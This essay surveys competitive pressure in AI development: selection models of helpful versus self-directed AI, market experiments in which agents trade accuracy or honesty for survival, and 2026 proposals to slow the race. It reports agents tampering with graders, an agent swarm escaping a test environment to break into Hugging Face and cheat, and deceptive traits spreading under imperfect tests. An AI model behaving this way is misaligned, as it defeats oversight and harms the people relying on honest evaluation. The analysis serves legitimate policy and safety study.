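This is highest where 0.8/(3 − f) = 0.2/f, which gives f = 0.6. Over ten years with two failures, a lineage with 60% helpful copies grows about 396-fold and an entirely helpful one 256-fold. An entirely self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure. Yet a self-directed copy leaves an average of 2.4 successors a year and a helpful one 1.8, so someone who looked only at yearly averages would expect self-directed copies to win.

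If people restore every copy alike, the insurance provides no benefit, because failures harm all lineages equally, and the best helpful share is zero. Smaller mistakes also lower the best share. If people restore all the helpful copies and a fraction q of the self-directed ones, it is 0.6 − 0.8q/(1 − q). This is one third when q is a quarter and falls to zero when q reaches three sevenths, about 43%. The same formula applies if people make no mistakes but a fraction q of the self-directed copies can restart without help.

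Lo and Zhao find both kinds of threshold in their model. If people can't tell helpful copies from others accurately enough, selection favours no helpfulness at all. The same happens if lineages can restore enough of their own copies, even when people choose perfectly.

Both conditions can gradually stop holding. AI lineages that invest in repairing themselves need people less. As copies multiply, the human help each one gets can also become too small to affect which lineages grow, provided that AI can keep growing without it. For people, checking which systems deserve help takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so those who skip it do better than those who check. As fewer people check, helpful AI loses its advantage.

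Even if AI remains somewhat helpful, it may not be helpful enough for people to survive. In the model, self-directed AI harms the human population, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. A shrinking population can offer AI less help, which weakens the reason for AI to be helpful and speeds up the decline. But if AI can't restore itself, human decline eventually hurts AI too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero.

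Penalties for bad behaviour can also fail when tests are imperfect. Weak penalties don't deter self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones can make it more worthwhile to look compliant or avoid the tests than to comply. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Boudry and Friederich argued in a reply that explaining selfish AI by deception assumes that the AI is already selfish. But in the model, evasion can spread without any plan to deceive, because systems that pass imperfect tests leave more successors.

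The model partly meets Cowen's request. In it, human preferences can favour helpful AI, but only while people can recognise it and it still needs them. The model cannot show how close the real world is to these thresholds, because its costs and failure rates are not measurements of actual AI markets. Besides being able to restart AI after a fault, people currently decide what to train and sell, which gives them far more influence over it. Rapid AI improvement could reduce that influence. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao warn that AI systems able to direct their own improvement may also move faster towards mistaken objectives, before anyone can assess whether they are safe.

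### A market for arithmetic

In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested selection directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 AI agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, an agent lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but an agent paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Agents that went bankrupt left the market. To replace each one, Pilgrim and colleagues picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite its prompt with some variation. A neutral condition had no money, and two randomly chosen agents left each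 round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The markets moved so quickly because of their prices. In the market that fined errors, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 units a round, and it needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round. It could break even only by writing 100 or fewer, which left little room for working out the answer. Surviving prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

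No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned to cheat. Accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes (the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82 across all agents). The market charged only for length, so answers got shorter and accuracy fell too, as the Price equation would predict.

Some of the improvement in the market that fined errors may have come from rewriting the prompts rather than from selection. Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, which had no selection, reaching 67%, perhaps because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, and the market that fined errors still finished significantly more accurate than the neutral one. In the token market, accuracy fell even though any tendency toward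 more elaborate prompts would have raised it.

Real markets are seldom this crude. Customers can check arithmetic with a calculator, and few would keep paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model, set the prices themselves and did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens. The token market better represents work that buyers can't or don't check, such as a long summary of documents they haven't read. Developers have reason to limit token use in such work because tokens cost money.

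### When buyers judge by appearances

Customers, voters and social media users usually reward whatever appeals to them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over such audiences. The models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons. A separate AI model checked the results for harmful content.

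With the second kind of training, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Its campaign messages won about 55% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5% of the time and had the largest increase in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is the 188.6% increase that El and Zou highlight. These problems appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

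Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between trained and untrained models. In the other two, Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.78% to as low as 5.53%, so winning an audience does not always require more falsehood. In a test of Llama's product descriptions, real people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but the evidence on sales, votes and engagement comes from simulated audiences.

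Developers could test for honesty and harm before selling a model, but selection can favor models whose faults the tests miss. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated models as bundles of beliefs. Each belief had a test score and a separate true value to the world, and models that scored better left more copies. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it scored well but did harm.

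In one version, beliefs came from three groups: good ones that scored well, neutral ones that scored poorly, and harmful ones that scored as well as the good. When the harmful group made up 10% of the starting beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the other groups could also contain some harmful beliefs that scored well. The share rose because the test removed neutral beliefs but did not separate harmful ones from good ones. Deception fell substantially without loss of test performance only when Eicher combined mutation, better evaluators and tests that changed over time.

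The simulation assumes that harmful traits which pass the tests already exist, so it can't show how common they are in real models. It suggests that a fixed test becomes less useful the longer developers select on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that buyers will prefer honest models is therefore most plausible where buyers can check the work and are themselves harmed by errors. Better tests would help a customer misled by a sales pitch, but a campaign that uses AI to win votes might know that its messages are false and still choose the model that writes them.

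## Proposals for restraining the race, and how they have fared

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has no separate programme for competitive pressures, and its proposals that bear on racing are scattered through its later advice on when and how to prepare for grand challenges. Some challenges can wait until superintelligent AI can help, but the paper lists competitive pressures among those where some chances to act may disappear before then. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians and chief executives stay in office for years, and rivals may agree to share power only while each still fears losing.

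### Sharing power before anyone has won

The United States and China could promise now that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might agree, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of everything.

A guaranteed fifth of the resources has the same expected size as a 20% chance of getting them all, but it is worth more if extra resources matter less to someone who already has a lot. Suppose a share x is worth √x. The guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. A side with a 20% chance of winning would settle for as little as 4%, since √0.04 = 0.2, and a side with an 80% chance would settle for 64%. Any split that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36% is therefore better for both than racing.

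Overconfidence can remove this room for agreement. If the leader thinks it has a 90% chance, it will want at least 81%, and if the laggard thinks it has a 50% chance, it will want at least 25%. The two demands add up to 106%.

The deal also loses its appeal for anyone who values resources linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good. To them, the certain fifth and the gamble are both worth 0.2. A government that mainly wants its people safe and comfortable probably values resources closer to their square root, and a movement that wants to fill as much of space as possible is closer to linear, with locust values at the extreme. But even linear rivals have a reason to deal if the race is dangerous. If racing carried a 10% chance of destroying everything, rivals with otherwise 80% and 20% chances of winning would expect only 72% and 18% of the resources. With a deal, they could divide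 the missing 10%.

The harder problem is getting the winner to keep the deal, since giving up a fifth would then reduce the winner's value from 1 to about 0.89, with nothing in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help bind the parties, for instance through "treaty bots" that enforce an agreement or automated armies that verifiably obey it. But the deal is attractive only until someone wins, and AI that can enforce it may not exist by then.

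### Buying time

A leading country or coalition could build up a large lead and use it to go slowly through the most dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could also promise laggards a share of the benefits to give them less reason to catch up, but admit that such a promise is very hard to make credible. Building the lead is also a form of racing, and a rival that expects to become defenceless may be tempted to strike first.

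Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for a version of this plan. It wants democracies to build the most capable systems first because it thinks the political systems where AI is built will shape the rules for using it. The Toda Peace Institute objected that a coalition of democracies weakens its claim to write rules for the world if it excludes others. The institute proposed a process at the UN General Assembly for verifying what developers of the most advanced AI are doing.

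Merging all the developers into one project would end the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that although this would reduce the pressure to cut corners, it would increase the risk that a few people end up with all the power.

Governments could instead slow the fastest growth by requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released, or by protecting AI systems that may matter morally. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries without them would pull ahead.

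Their least intuitive suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers find better algorithms now, fewer remain to be found once AI does the research, so the loop of AI improving AI would reach its hardware limits earlier. Progress would be spread over more years and peak at a lower rate. But careful developers would have to speed up now, which rivals could hardly distinguish from racing, and everyone would have less time to prepare before the explosion began. The opportunity may already have passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors.

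### Space, strikes and secret negotiators

A race for resources in space might be easier to prevent than to stop, because nobody has much to lose yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse list bans on owning space resources, a requirement for UN approval, and rules that would take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Missions to other stars could require broad international consent. They expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost 60 years. But a country that accepted a limit when asteroids were worth little might break it once they became very valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a clear ban would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could, though this depends on those countries noticing the violation in time.

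AI researchers could collectively refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "union of concerned computer scientists" and warn that it would lose most of its power once AI could do the researchers' jobs. The closest example is from July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter described by IFP, a think tank. They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, and asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination. They did not threaten to stop work, and if they were right about automation, such a threat would soon carry little weight.

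Cooperative AI negotiators that forget the secrets they see would work only if each side trusted that the other's negotiator, and the computer it runs on, did forget them. The rigged software for nuclear inspections suggests that this would be hard to check. Some of the mistrust might ease if developers published exact rules for how their AI behaves and outsiders could confirm that it follows them, because a rival would then know how much it had to fear.

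### A model of the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery, models a race in which each competitor trades safety for speed and an accident hurts everyone. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Learning how strong a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. A competitor that finds it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to rush, but two that find they are level will race harder.

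A much simpler version, invented here, can be worked out by hand. Two companies each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their AI causes no disaster if they win. A company's chance of winning is

½ + d × (rival's safety − own safety)

where d is how much speed matters. The winner gets everything if its AI is safe, and after a disaster nobody gets anything. When each company makes its best reply to the other, both choose s = 1/(2d). With d = 1, that is a 50% chance of disaster. Each company then expects a quarter of the prize, although both would expect half if they were completely safe. With d = 2, the chance of disaster is 75%.

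Now suppose the companies have agreed that the winner will give the loser a share b. The safety level becomes

s = (1 − b) / (2d(1 − 2b))

With d = 1, a promise of 20% cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 33%, and a promise of one third reduces it to zero. With d = 2, the 20% promise cuts the chance only from 75% to 67%. In the model, value rises linearly with resources, so power-sharing can make a race safer even for people who would see no other benefit in it. Power-sharing works only if both companies believe the promise, and real companies can also misjudge how dangerous their own AI is.

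In 2026, the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy reported on new research that found competition can make the race to artificial general intelligence less safe.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

Well before the alarm of 2026, companies had started to make their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

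Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally in a new version of the policy, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is very close to the adjustment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, although the new policy only permits lower standards and does not show that Anthropic has lowered them.

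Companies sometimes slow down without an agreement. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Axios). Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide how fast AI advances.

### The September agreement to slow down

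In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on their tasks. On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to take only the first step on its own. Amodei said that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, and that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

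His rivals responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators. None of the four committed to a particular speed, so there was no way to tell later whether they had followed through.

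Competition with China limited how much restraint AI companies could offer. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This repeats the strong-lead proposal and makes the time available for safety depend on the size of the lead, which no company can measure well. Anthropic's public policy chief also called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries like China, which would help preserve the lead but might make China less willing to cooperate.

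The companies also had reasons to doubt each other. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors added to the pressure, and AI stocks fell in the days after the announcements. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cited an estimate that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which they can recover only by staying ahead of competitors.

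An enforceable agreement is the obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma, but competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

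*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already raised the legal problem. Under its proposed scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause, and others would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. The paper named antitrust law as a main obstacle. A government could remove that obstacle by making the pause mandatory.

### What had happened by December

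The US government chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but referred only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, and Trump said he would not stifle the technology.

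Talks with China produced less. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

Outside evaluation made the most progress. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Amodei would count this as a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits who joined because of such a practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Outside evaluation is fairly easy to spread this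 way because it slows a company down only a little.

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These launches broke no promise, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, but nothing about them suggests that the September statements slowed anyone down.

The first specific limits came on November 30, when Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic also adopted some limits itself. According to Parekh's newsletter (2026), it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted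 the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The gap between these numbers suggests how much a company will give up on its own. If AI work grows 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse start from, it grows by about 13% in 14 days, 70% in 60 days and 120% in 90 days. A rival that did not wait would therefore gain far less from Anthropic's limit than from the proposed one. Even so, Anthropic set its limit without requiring others to match it, which a simple race model would not predict. Investors did not punish it that day either, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, though the rise may have had other causes.

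### The case against slowing down

Some critics think restraint would make AI more dangerous. Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the safety movement would put AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He also argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would stop the public from understanding AI and building defences against it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

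MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same danger in a single merged project. How serious it is depends on the kind of restraint. Letting evaluators into several competing companies leaves all the companies in business, but a licensing system that only the largest could afford might force the others out. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they wanted rules that favoured themselves. Anthropic's November limits partly meet that challenge.

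Others want a slowdown but don't trust the companies to run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint. A leader can benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead. It can also slow down most easily, so its position doesn't show that its concern is insincere.

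The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours restricting companies according to how risky their work is. This gives them a reason to share safer methods, even much less efficient ones. But risk assessments involve judgement, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. The project recommends moving from national to international pacing as early as possible.

Delay would also postpone AI's medical benefits, which Amodei thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Each year of delay could therefore lead to deaths that faster progress would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. On those figures, the delay would be expected to save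 more lives than it lost, even if AI could have prevented every death that year. The opposite would be true if the reduction in risk were much smaller, or if the year only allowed less careful developers to catch up.
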